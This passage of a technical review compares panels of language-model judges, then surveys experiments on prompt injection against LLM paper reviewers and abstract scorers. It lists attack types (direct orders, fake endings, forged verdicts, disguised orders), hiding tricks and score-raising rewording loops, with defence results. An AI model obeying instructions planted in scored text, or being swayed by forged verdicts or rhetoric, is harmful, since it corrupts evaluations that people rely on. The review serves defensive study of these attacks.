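A majority vote gives all judges equal weight, which seems wasteful when some are more reliable. The best-known alternative, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each judge's reliability without needing known correct answers. It starts with provisional labels, such as the majority's, and uses them to build a table for each judge. The table shows how often the judge gives each label when the provisional label is, for instance, "trial" or "not a trial". The method then uses the tables to recalculate the probability of each label for each text, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize. If a judge labels nearly every text "trial", its "trial" labels end up with little influence and its "not a trial" labels with more.

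On Kohli's data, this method scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the plain majority's 72.0%, and made almost no difference on SNLI or RewardBench. On AlphaNLI it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. The results are probably poor because the method assumes that judges err independently given the true label. Judges that share mistakes agree with one another, so the method treats them as reliable.

Weighting each model's vote by its accuracy, which can only be measured with known correct answers, gave 72.2% on MNLI and no gain elsewhere. Kohli also tried weights that reduce the influence of models that make the same mistakes. These closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. No weighting can produce the correct label for the 51 items that none of the nine models labelled correctly.

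### Why the effective size depends on the target

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 newer models from ten companies on samples from the same three datasets. Measured by whether their answers were right or wrong, the 32 models provided 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, no more than Kohli's nine models did.

| Dataset | Best of Kohli's nine | Vote of the nine | Best of Li and colleagues' 32 | Vote of the 32 |
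|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 68.6% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 85.3% | 86.5% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 93.5% | 93.0% |

The larger panel beat its best member on SNLI, so the task itself doesn't rule this out. It also beat its average member on all three datasets, by 2.4 to 5.3 points. The case for using a panel as insurance against choosing a poor model is also stronger here, since Grok 4.6 was the least accurate of the 32 models on MNLI and the most accurate on AlphaNLI.

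Accuracy suits a user who needs one label per text, but another user might want to know how people would divide over a text. Suppose 60% of people choose the first label for a text, 30% the second and 10% the third. A model that picks the second label and one that picks the third are both wrong when scored against the most common label. Their different answers are still useful for estimating how people would divide, because together they reflect part of the human spread.

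Li and colleagues therefore ask how many randomly chosen people would match the human shares as closely as the panel does. They measure closeness by squared error. For the item above, one random person's answer has an expected squared error of

1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54,

and the answers of m people have an expected error of 0.54 / m. If all 32 models choose the first label, the panel's error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26, so it does as well as 0.54 / 0.26, or about 2.1, people. Yet the same unanimous panel is perfect if the task is to name the most common answer. If the models instead split 80%, 20% and 0%, the error falls to 0.06 and the panel is worth nine people, although the winning label hasn't changed.

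By this measure, the 32 models together were worth 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI across all items. Adding any number of similar models would raise these values only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

By a separate measure, based on how varied the models' deviations from the human shares are, the same panels count as 4.2 to 6.5 people. This measure can mislead because it ignores whether two models deviate in the same direction or in opposite ones. In the paper's example, people split evenly on each of four yes-or-no items. In one panel, models A and B always agree with each other, and so do C and D. In another, the two models in each pair always give opposite answers. Both panels get the same score for variety, but the second reproduces the even split on all four items and the first on only two.

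### Choosing the members

If shared mistakes are the problem, a panel of the most accurate models may be a poor choice, because those models may all fail on the same texts. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and examined every panel they could form by replacing at most two. They did this on the three datasets, then repeated it with a somewhat different set of 32 models on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity.

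In all eight cases, some replacement improved both accuracy and variety. When the researchers looked for the most varied panel that was also more accurate than the starting one, variety rose by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. For the panel of seven on SNLI, they replaced the most accurate and fourth most accurate models with the ones ranked 30th and 32nd, and accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.0%. The removed models had largely duplicated other members of the panel, while their weaker replacements made mistakes on different items.

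Panels chosen primarily for accuracy beat the best single model by 2.5 points on MNLI, 3.3 on SNLI and 1.1 on AlphaNLI. A well-chosen panel can therefore do better than its best member.

These gains are probably overstated, because Li and colleagues chose the panels and measured their accuracy on the same items. Each search covered thousands of candidate panels, some of which will look good by luck. The smallest gain, 0.1 points, amounts to one item in 1,000. The researchers repeated the search on the full language-inference datasets with six of the models replaced. Variety again rose, by 24% to 48%, but accuracy rose by only 0.03 to 0.26 points, and they again chose and measured the panels on the same items. Anyone copying the method should choose panel members on one set of labelled abstracts and measure the panel's accuracy on another.

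### A law-exam panel and the effect of severity

The largest reported gain of a panel over its best member comes from grading law exams. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) had 27 models grade 71 criminal-law and 16 public-law answers by German students from 0 to 18. It measured agreement with expert grades using a weighted kappa, whose penalty grows with the square of the gap between two grades.

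One panel had three fairly small open models, which received the marking scheme and a sample solution. The best single model reached a kappa of 0.336 in criminal law. Taking the lowest of the three grades for each answer raised this to 0.488, while taking the median raised it only to 0.365.

The contrast between the two rules suggests that most of the gain came from correcting the models' leniency. Models tended to grade the criminal-law answers too generously. The median grade from a second panel, made up of larger open models, was at least two points too high on 53.5% of them. Taking the lowest of several grades reduces this inflation and raises kappa, even if the panel members add no independent information. Subtracting a point or two from one model's grades might have much the same effect, but the study doesn't include that comparison. On a task where models are already too strict, taking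 the lowest grade would make the results less accurate.

The panel of larger models gives better evidence for combining judgements because it takes the median, which has no built-in tendency to lower grades. Its kappa in public law was 0.881, compared with 0.790 for its best member, although this comparison is based on 16 answers. In criminal law the gain was only 0.014, and with less informative prompts the panels sometimes failed to beat their best members. GPT-5 alone did better than either panel, with 0.911 in public law and 0.599 in criminal law. But a university can run the open panels on its own computers and keep students' work private.

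The experts' grades are uncertain. *GPBAM* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German public-law essays that takes the median score of three models, cites evidence that the lowest and highest human marks for the same law answer differ by 6.5 points on average, also on a scale from 0 to 18. Because the reference grades are so noisy, small differences in kappa between a panel and its members mean little.

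### Averaging repeated runs and different models

Research assessors often use a cheaper kind of averaging, in which one model scores the same paper several times. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* tested this on 2,780 health and life-science papers with models of several sizes, including Gemma 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1. Averaging improved the match with human scores so consistently that the paper calls it a seemingly universal success. The study used two sets of human scores. One was the departmental average, which earlier studies used as a proxy for article quality. The other came from one of the researchers, who scored every paper himself but isn't an expert in the six fields.

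Averaging repeated runs helps partly because it breaks ties between the many papers that a model gives the same score. A paper that gets 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 stars averages 3.2, which separates it from one that gets 3 every time. But averaging doesn't remove the model's biases.

The effective-votes formula shows how much averaging can do for numerical scores. Suppose each of k sets of scores correlates with expert scores at c, and any two sets correlate with each other at r (here the correlation between the scores themselves, rather than between mistakes). If all the sets have the same spread, their average correlates with the expert scores at

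c × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r)).

If five runs of one model each correlate with experts at 0.30 and with each other at 0.80, their average correlates with experts at 0.33. If single runs of two different models each correlate with experts at 0.30 but with each other at only 0.50, their average correlates with experts at 0.35. Adding a second model can therefore improve the correlation with experts more than adding four runs of the first.

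That holds only if the second model is about as good as the first. Suppose one model correlates with experts at 0.30 and another at 0.20. If the two correlate with each other at 0.70, their average correlates with experts at 0.27, worse than the better model alone. If they correlate with each other at 0.30, the average reaches 0.31. A weaker model improves the panel only if it differs enough from the others. Li and colleagues found the same for votes in their searches.

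### Panels that screen abstracts

Judging whether an abstract meets a review's criteria differs from judging whether one sentence implies another, because abstracts are longer, relevant ones are rare, and the correct answer often depends on the full paper. People also disagreed unusually often about the language-inference items. At least 80 of the 100 annotators agreed on only 179 of Kohli's 1,000 MNLI items. Even on those clear items, the nine models provided only 2.67 effective votes, so ambiguity isn't the main reason for the overlap among the models.

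Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, reran the searches for 23 medical reviews and had five models screen all 119,695 abstracts. The original reviewers had ultimately included 271 of these papers. The researchers then combined the models in pairs and tested two rules, keeping a paper if either model voted for it or only if both did.

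The best pair was GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a paper kept if either model voted for it. Pairs were ranked by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of relevant papers kept and the share of irrelevant papers excluded. GPT-4o alone found 245 of the 271 relevant papers, Sonnet alone found 223, and the pair found 254. The pair also let through about 400 more irrelevant papers than the roughly 6,100 GPT-4o let through alone. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.926 for GPT-4o alone to 0.941 for the pair.

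Here too the models shared many of their mistakes. GPT-4o missed 26 relevant papers and Sonnet missed 48. If their errors were independent, they would have missed about five of the same papers (26 × 48 / 271), but they missed 17 of the same papers, a correlation of 0.41. The published results for GPT-4o, Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 imply correlations between 0.29 and 0.41 for the six pairs, with an average of 0.36. Kohli's averages for the three language-inference datasets were 0.33 to 0.39. At a correlation of 0.36, four models provide about 1.9 effective votes, and no number of similar models would provide more than 2.8.

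This agreement is good evidence that heavy overlap in models' mistakes isn't limited to language inference, though the exact match may be a coincidence. The screening figures cover only mistakes on relevant papers. They pool 23 reviews, and if some reviews were harder than others, that alone would raise the correlation. Some abstracts may also have lacked the information that led reviewers to include the paper, in which case every model would tend to miss those papers. The models date from 2024, but the mistakes of the newer models that Li and colleagues tested overlap just as much on language inference.

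People's mistakes seem to overlap less than models' do. Sanghera and colleagues cite an estimate that one trained screener finds 87% of relevant papers and two working together find 97%. Two screeners whose mistakes were independent would find about 98%, so the human pair loses little to shared mistakes. This comparison is rough because the estimate comes from other reviews.

Four of the study's model pairs found every relevant paper in the full set of abstracts, but this is little evidence about the value of panels, because all four included GPT-3.5 with a prompt that strongly favoured inclusion. GPT-3.5 found all 271 papers on its own, but also let through 58% of the irrelevant ones. When one vote is enough to keep a paper, adding a second model can't lower that percentage.

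Keeping a paper when either model accepts it also makes a screen more lenient. A user can do the same with one model by lowering its threshold, as in the test on depression studies. A fair test would compare the pair with the better of its two models, with that model's threshold set to leave people the same number of papers to read. Sanghera and colleagues couldn't make this comparison directly because their models gave only yes-or-no answers.

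Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues found in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* that Gemini 2.5 Pro was well suited to catching relevant abstracts and the GPT-5 family to excluding irrelevant ones. They call panels of models a promising way to balance the two aims. Combining models may do no more than changing the threshold if the models differ mainly in how strict they are, but it can do better if they also recognise different relevant papers.

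Disagreement within a panel can also show people which answers to check. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was right 90.9% of the time when its models all agreed and 63.1% of the time when they didn't. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* describes a review in which Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout screened the abstracts, and people settled disagreements and cases where the models were unsure.

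In a hand-labelled sample for that review, Llama 3.3 found 67.5% of the relevant papers and Scout found 80%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 6.5% of the relevant papers (0.325 × 0.20). If Llama 3.3 also missed everything that Scout missed, both would miss 20%. Under this procedure, no one reads the papers that both models confidently reject, so the reviewers would have to read a random sample of them to estimate how many relevant papers they are losing.

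## Experiments with instructions hidden in the text

The studies of agreement and of panels used texts whose authors weren't trying to influence a model. An author who wants to influence the scoring model can add an embedded instruction, a passage that tells the model what to answer. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Most experiments on scientific texts use whole papers submitted for peer review, so their results apply only partly to abstracts.

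### Why an embedded instruction can work

The model receives the criteria and the abstract as a single sequence of words, so it has only the wording and position of each sentence to tell one from the other. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) trace this weakness to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and note that attackers have quickly found ways around each new defence.

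Companies train their models to put the operator's instructions first. This makes a model less likely to follow instructions in the text it is scoring, but doesn't rule it out. Marking where the abstract begins and ends doesn't solve the problem either, because the marks are words in the same sequence as the abstract and an author can imitate them.

The attacks in these experiments fall into a few broad types:

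- direct orders, which ask for a high score and may tell the model to disregard what came before;
- fake endings, which imitate the completion of the scoring task so that the author's request looks like the next task;
- forged verdicts, which report that an organiser or an earlier check has already approved the text;
- disguised orders, which hide the request in scrambled words, symbols or a puzzle;
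- searched texts, which a program finds by trying many wordings and keeping those that raise the score.

Searching for an effective attack doesn't always work better than using a fixed template. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive search was the most effective attack on four of five models, with success rates of up to 73.8%. But *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that a fixed template combining several tricks beat every search tested within a limited budget.

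### What an acceptance rate can show

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The models saw the papers in three versions: unchanged, with a short request for high scores placed in front, and with a short request for low scores. A rating of "borderline accept" or better counted as acceptance. These are the acceptance rates for seven of the models:

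| Model | No instruction | Request for high scores | Request for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% |

The 100% for Mistral Medium is almost no evidence that the request for high scores worked, because the model accepted 99% of the papers without it, all but about ten. The 100% for GPT-5-mini is strong evidence, because that model rejected about 460 papers without the request and none with it. Of the other models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted more than 95% without an instruction. But most of the ten models gave positive ratings far more often than the human reviewers, who did so 43% of the time, even though the prompt stated that the conference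 accepts fewer than a quarter of its submissions.

For lenient models, asking for low scores is a better test. This request took Mistral Medium from 99% to 0%, so the model clearly follows embedded instructions. Testers can use this request even though no author would. They can also start with papers that the model rejects, so that their scores have room to rise when the text asks for high ones.

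Three models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, hardly reacted to the hidden instructions. Qwen3's acceptance rate rose slightly whether the instruction favored acceptance or rejection, which looks like noise. But these three models also gave ratings that aren't on the conference's scale in 56% to 70% of their reviews. Keuper suggests that models that follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate. If so, resistance that comes from following instructions poorly is of little use to anyone who needs the model to apply criteria.

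### Why results conflict

Collu and colleagues first tested a hidden instruction that had been found in real manuscripts. They added it to two papers that ICLR had rejected and had GPT-4o review each version five times. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. The original ratings left little room for an increase, so the clearer evidence that the instruction failed is that GPT-4o still listed weaknesses, which the instruction prohibited.

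Collu and colleagues then wrote stronger instructions and tested them on 26 rejected papers with GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Some instructions asked for a favourable review. Others told the model to refuse to review the paper, or to include a phrase that would reveal the review was machine-written. They report that the attacks generally worked, especially when the instruction included markers suited to the model. An author who doesn't know which model will be used can include several versions. The inserted phrase is a clearer sign that an attack worked than a favourable review is, because an ordinary review would hardly ever contain the phrase by chance.

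Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested the largest set of attacks on paper reviewing in *When Reject Turns into Accept*. They adapted 15 strategies, hid each in tiny white type on the last page of a paper, and had 13 models score the result on seven criteria, for up to 35 points in total. Eight open models read 200 documents: 125 rejected papers, 45 accepted papers and 30 empty conference templates. Five commercial models read a subset of 50. The templates contain no research, so accepting one is always a mistake.

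The most successful attack scrambled the request and left the model to reassemble it. It raised the acceptance rate of Mistral Small, an open model, by 86 percentage points. Among commercial models, the largest rise was 13 percentage points, or about six papers, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 15 strategies raised the acceptance rate of GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini, although one raised the average score GPT-5-mini gave by 1.84 points. Some attacks backfired. For example, claims of wide support in the field lowered the average score given by Falcon 3, another open model, by about four points.

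GPT-5-mini therefore obeyed a plain request in every paper Keuper tested, but changed no decisions in response to Sahoo and colleagues' 15 attacks, which were more elaborate. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Keuper put the request before the paper, while Sahoo and colleagues put theirs at the end. Their prompt also told the model to act as a meticulous reviewer and included a correction for bias, so an attack may have had to raise a paper's score much more to get it accepted. Each result describes GPT-5-mini with a particular prompt and threshold, facing particular attacks, rather than the model in general.

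### Tests on current models

In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of the open model GLM-5. The models had to block harmful requests to a chatbot and detect phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if a model caught the text before the attack and passed it afterwards.

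Direct orders no longer had much effect. On harmful requests, direct orders and simple excuses got at most 6% of the blocked texts through. The paper treats the 6% as a small but real effect because its confidence interval excludes zero. But the language models changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their decisions when they reread an unchanged text, so the 6% is hard to distinguish from noise.

Forged verdicts worked better. With a payload that combined two of them, including a made-up result from an earlier moderation service, GPT-6 Astra let through 33% of the phishing emails it had previously caught, GPT-5.6 Sol 28%, and the GLM models 8% to 11%. On harmful requests, forged verdicts got at most 9% past any of the language models. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the task, at least for Jev, a commercial judge that showed the same contrast. A judge can check a harmful request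 against a list of hazards, but recognising phishing means weighing the sender, links, urgency and tone together. Grading the quality of research from an abstract is more like recognising phishing, while checking for a randomised trial is more like matching a rule.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, also found that a forged verdict worked better than the other handwritten attacks. They had GPT-5 write 100 artificial papers, then inserted a message from the supposed conference organisers saying that the paper had already been accepted. GPT-4.1 gave 79% of these papers a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9, compared with 1% without the message and 60% with the best of the other handwritten attacks. Averaged over paper review, CV screening, code review and email summaries, GPT-5.6 gave the attacker's preferred result 61% of the time with the forged message and 8% without it. On Llama 3.1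 8B, texts found by search worked better than the forged message on email summaries and code review, and equally well on the other two tasks.

A model that has learned to ignore instructions in a text may still treat a false report as evidence. In the phishing experiment, forged fields containing a verdict on the email got more phishing emails past Jev than fields containing only a claim of an administrator's approval. This is consistent with the success of the organisers' message, which included a decision as well as a source.

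### The effect of the criterion and the prompt

Li, Xu and colleagues built RobustJudge, a framework covering 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models. It starts from deliberately poor answers to tasks such as translating, summarising and writing code. In one test, a model scores the poor answer before and after an attack. In another, the model chooses between the poor answer and a good one. On translations, the strongest attack succeeded 94.6% of the time in the scoring test but made four models choose the poor answer in only 51.1% of comparisons.

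A lenient criterion explains part of this gap. The scoring test counts an attack as a success if the following is above zero:

(score after − score before) / 10 − (quality after − quality before)

"Quality" is an automatic measure of how well the answer matches a reference. The formula subtracts the change in quality so that a higher score for a real improvement doesn't count as a successful attack. But adding an irrelevant instruction can lower the measured quality. If quality falls from 0.50 to 0.45 and the model's score stays at 3, the formula gives 0.05, and the attack counts as a success even though it didn't change the score.

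The size of the change matters as well as the success rate. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.8% of the time by this criterion, but the average value of the formula was 0.118, or about 1.2 points out of 10. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 92.1% and 0.256. Of the ten models compared, GPT-4o had the lowest average change, and JudgeLM-13B, which was trained specifically for judging, had the lowest success rate, at 62.3%. For a classifier that labels abstracts, the number of labels that change is more informative than the success rate or the average change.

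The operator's prompt changed the failure rate by well over 40 percentage points in some cases, and no prompt was safest for every model. With a fake ending in the text, Llama 3.1 8B failed to prefer the good translation in 6.7% of comparisons under a plain prompt and 73.3% under one from Google. A third prompt, from the Arena-Hard benchmark, cut Llama's failures to zero but raised Mistral 7B's from 37.5% to 96.3%.

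Li, Xu and colleagues then searched for a more robust prompt by swapping its components one at a time. The resulting prompt cut Mistral's rate from 96.3% to 14.2%. But for OpenChat 3.5, the model they had used in the search, the average failure rate over three attacks rose from 2.1% with the original Arena-Hard prompt to 6.1% with the new one. Someone who changes the model behind a scorer therefore has to repeat the attack tests even if the prompt stays the same.

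### Defences for a single scorer

The simplest defences use only the prompt's wording to separate instructions from data. The operator puts marks around the text, warns the model not to obey it, or repeats the criteria after it. In RobustJudge's translation test, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time without a defence, and none of these measures lowered that rate. They did little harm to the scoring of honest texts.

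Stronger methods train the model to ignore instructions in the data, or find and remove the suspicious passage. How well they work depends on the length of the text. Liu and colleagues tested them on three older benchmarks, whose texts run from tens to a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), and on their own long documents. With three of these methods, the success rate of a combined attack fell from 28–67% to 1% or less on the short texts, but was still 45–91% on the long documents. Abstracts are closer in length to the short texts, so these defences may work much better for an abstract classifier than for a system that reads whole papers. One of them, MetaSecAlign 8B, is a retrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, so someone who wants to keep using a commercial model can't use it.

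A system's design can also separate instructions from the scored text more strictly than prompt wording does. Jev generates no text, its user fixes the questions in advance, and the author of the scored text can't write in the field that holds them. This stopped every forgery on harmful requests, but up to 29% of the phishing emails that Jev had caught got through once they included a forged verdict. Protecting the questions doesn't stop false information in the text from affecting the answers.

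Filters look for attacks before the scorer reads the text, but their error rates can be high. On long papers, Prompt Guard, a small classifier built for this purpose, missed 62% of attacks, while its successor missed none but flagged 75% of honest papers. In RobustJudge, asking a language model whether a text contained an attack cut the attacks' success rate to 27% but also rejected a third of honest answers. Breaking words into unusual pieces before scoring cut the rate further, to 17%, but left ordinary scoring less than a third as useful.

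Current models do much better on short texts. Li, Huang and colleagues asked the five language models whether the output of a software tool contained an instruction meant to change an assistant's behaviour. The models caught 95 to 98 of 100 attacks and raised no false alarms on 100 clean texts. An operator could ask a model the same question about each abstract, separately from the scoring.

People need to check the results of even a good filter. Suppose 10 of 10,000 abstracts contain a hidden instruction. A filter that catches 95% of them finds nine or ten. If the filter raised no false alarms in a test on 100 clean texts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, and it would then flag about 300 honest abstracts. A person can look through 300 abstracts, but excluding them automatically would do more damage than the ten attacks.

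### Attacks on plain abstracts

White or tiny type matters only when software extracts text from a formatted document. Keuper put instructions in both forms into a PDF and checked which tools passed them on. ChatGPT, the program PyMuPDF and one mode of Mistral's text-recognition service passed them on, while Google's Gemini website and a Mistral mode that reads the page as an image dropped them. An abstract from a database normally arrives as plain text without fonts or colours, so instructions can't be hidden in it this way. Anyone who extracts abstracts from PDFs can use a tool that reads the page as an image.

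Even a visible instruction can go unnoticed, because a classifier may process thousands of abstracts that its users don't read. The author still takes a bigger risk than with white text, since other people may read a published abstract and notice the instruction. That risk is smaller for a manuscript that only an editor will see.

Abstracts are short enough to search easily for phrases typical of hidden instructions, but Collu and colleagues evaded such searches by splitting keywords and by replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Converting the lookalikes back before searching would counter the second method. The search will also flag some honest abstracts, particularly those of papers about prompt injection.

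Forged verdicts are harder to filter out of abstracts. Many abstracts state the type of study under its own heading, and a false entry there looks like any other. A filter that looks for commands will miss it because it contains none. As with the invented placebo group in the sleep-drug example, readers can detect it only by checking the full paper or a trial register.

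## Experiments that reword a paper and leave its science unchanged

An author can mislead a scorer through choice of words, without giving it orders or inventing results. The clinic in the sleep-drug example reworded the same facts to make a before-and-after study look like a trial. Four studies from 2026 tested how much such rewording can raise the scores a language model gives to whole research papers. Scores changed in all four, but the evidence that the papers' merit stayed the same is weaker than the evidence that the scores changed.

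### When an edit counts as an attack

Clear writing is a virtue in a paper, so a higher score after an edit doesn't prove that the author fooled the scorer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, separate attacks from improvements with two functions. V(x) is the score that a consensus of careful experts would give manuscript x, and f(x) is the model's score. An edited version x′ is allowed if

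|V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance that reflects the ordinary noise in human reviewing. The edited text must also read like normal scientific writing, which a second language model checks by measuring how predictable the words are. Among the allowed versions, the author looks for the one with the highest f. The attack succeeds if f rises a lot while V hardly moves.

Suppose an attack may change the experts' score V by at most a tolerance of ε = 0.5, and an edit raises the model's score f from 4 to 6 out of 10. The edit is an attack if experts would give the two versions 4.0 and 4.2, but an improvement if they would give them 4.0 and 5.5. With a wider tolerance of ε = 1.5, an edit that raised both V and f by 1.2 points would count as an attack, even though the model responded exactly as the experts did. To show that the model scored wrongly, it is necessary to measure V and find that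 f rose clearly more.

### The search loop

Three of the four studies find effective rewordings by trial and error:

1. A language model writes several new versions of the text.
2. The reviewing model scores the paper with each version, usually several times.
3. The program keeps the version with the best result if it beats the current one.
4. The program repeats these steps, starting from what it has learned so far.

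The author needs only the reviewing model's output. Li, Zhang and colleagues usually ran five rounds with four versions each and six reviews per version, or 120 reviews. This took about five minutes and cost about $1 per conference paper. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Kaneko (2026) ran 32 rounds with eight versions each and eight reviews per version, or 2,048 queries per paper. He also gave the rewording model earlier versions with their scores, so it could learn which phrasing raised them. Keeping the highest of many noisy scores also produces some gain by chance.

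### Changing only the abstract

For each of five AI conferences, Kaneko collected 128 manuscripts that had been posted publicly but not accepted. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed the full papers, in which only the abstract changed. The program discarded any version that an automatic measure rated too far from the original in meaning. On the 0-to-10 scale used by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the original papers averaged 4.2 and plain paraphrases averaged 4.6. The search raised the average to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on which model did the rewording and whether it saw the whole paper or only the abstract. Results for the other four conferences followed the same pattern.

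The gap between plain paraphrase and search suggests that feedback from scores matters more than rewording itself. However, Kaneko describes the plain baseline only as sampling the same number of paraphrases. If the baseline's 4.6 is an average over those samples, part of the search's advantage comes from keeping the best version, not from learning which wordings the reviewer scores higher.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested 80 rejected conference papers. People had written 40 of them for ICLR 2025, and AI systems had generated the other 40 for Agents4Science, a conference that accepts such work. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash each served as both rewriter and reviewer. The abstract made up about 3.5% of each paper's text. The researchers changed it in three ways:

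- meaning-preserving: paraphrase the abstract without changing any claim;
- rewriting: compose a new abstract from a summary of the paper;
- overclaiming: frame the contributions more strongly.

A rewording counted as a success only if it raised the average score across eight reviews and the rise was statistically significant at the 5% level. The best of the three strategies for each paper succeeded for about 38% of papers. Among the successes, the average gain was 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

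If rewording had no effect, each strategy would pass this test on about 5% of papers, and the best of three on at most 15%. The observed 38% is well above that. The researchers also report that scores rose at least slightly for more than 60% of papers, but this is weak evidence, because one of three attempts will often score higher by chance.

The effect was weaker on 20 medical papers that *Nature Communications* had published or was about to publish. With the rewriting strategy alone, scores rose significantly for four papers with Gemini and for one with GPT-5.4 Mini, and one in 20 is what chance would produce. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that length explains the difference, since the abstract is only about 1.5% of these longer papers. If so, a classifier that reads only the abstract may be more vulnerable to rewriting than any of the reviewers in these experiments. Length may not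 be the whole explanation, though, because the journal papers also differed in subject and quality, and the models reviewed them under a different rubric.

### Changing the presentation throughout

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, allowed edits to most of a paper's prose. They collected over 500 unpublished preprints on machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing, and divided each into three zones. Their program could freely rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. It could rephrase the description of the methods and the analysis of results as long as the facts stayed the same. It could not change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs.

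In each of up to eight rounds, the program read three reviews of the paper, chose from more than 20 editing strategies, edited the paper and obtained three new reviews. It kept the new version only if a judge model found the praise clearly stronger and the criticism not much harsher, and if a combined measure, based mainly on the score, beat the previous best. An attack counted as successful if the average score rose by at least one point out of 10. Attacks succeeded on 87.0% of papers with Claude Sonnet 4, 79.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58.4% with GPT-5-mini, an average of 75.1%. The average gain across all papers, including the failures, was 1.21 points.

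Rereading an unchanged paper gave scores with a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28, so that variation can't explain a gain of 1.21. But those figures come from identical texts. A neutral paraphrase might change the scores more, and Yang and colleagues didn't test one.

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of wording affect AI reviews. They took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper along one dimension at a time, once in each direction. For example, one version made the paper's claims of novelty more assertive, and another made them more cautious. Five models reviewed the rewritten papers: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

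These researchers kept every rewrite, whichever way its score moved, so their averages aren't inflated by selecting rewrites that happened to score well. The assertive or elaborate versions raised scores by 0.16 points on average, and the cautious or plain versions lowered them by 0.14. Combining all six score-raising changes in one rewrite raised scores by an average of 0.38 points when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but by only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did.

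### Why the success rates can't be compared

The headline results measure different things:

| Study | Text that could change | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko | Abstract | Average ICLR-scale score before and after the search | 4.2 before, 5.2 to 6.4 after |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Abstract | Share of rejected papers with a significant rise, best of three strategies | About 38% |
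| Yang and colleagues | Most of the prose | Share of papers that gain at least one point | 75.1% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Whole paper, one dimension at a time | Average change over all rewrites | +0.16 or −0.14 |

The same edit can succeed by one criterion and fail by another. Suppose all eight reviews give a paper 4 out of 10, and after an edit three give it 4 and five give it 5. The average rises by 0.63, which is statistically significant and so meets the standard of Li, Zhang and colleagues, but is too small to meet that of Yang and colleagues.

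Yang and colleagues make a fairer comparison by running their own version of Kaneko's search on a subset of their papers and judging it by their own criterion. With Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, changing only the abstract succeeded for 36.7% of papers and raised scores by 0.46 on average, while their full method succeeded for 86.7% and raised scores by 1.53. With Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 30.0% and 0.27 for the abstract, and 73.3% and 1.02 for the full method. Much of the difference between the 38% and the 75% is probably due to editing more of the text and choosing the edits better.

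The average gains from changing only the abstract are also closer between studies than they first appear. If 38% of the papers that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested gained 1.31 or 0.88 points and the others didn't change, the average over all papers would be about 0.50 or 0.33, near the 0.46 and 0.27 that Yang and colleagues found. Kaneko's own gains of 1.0 to 2.2 points are larger, perhaps because he searched for longer and started only with papers that his reviewing models had scored low.

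### Low scores and regression to the mean

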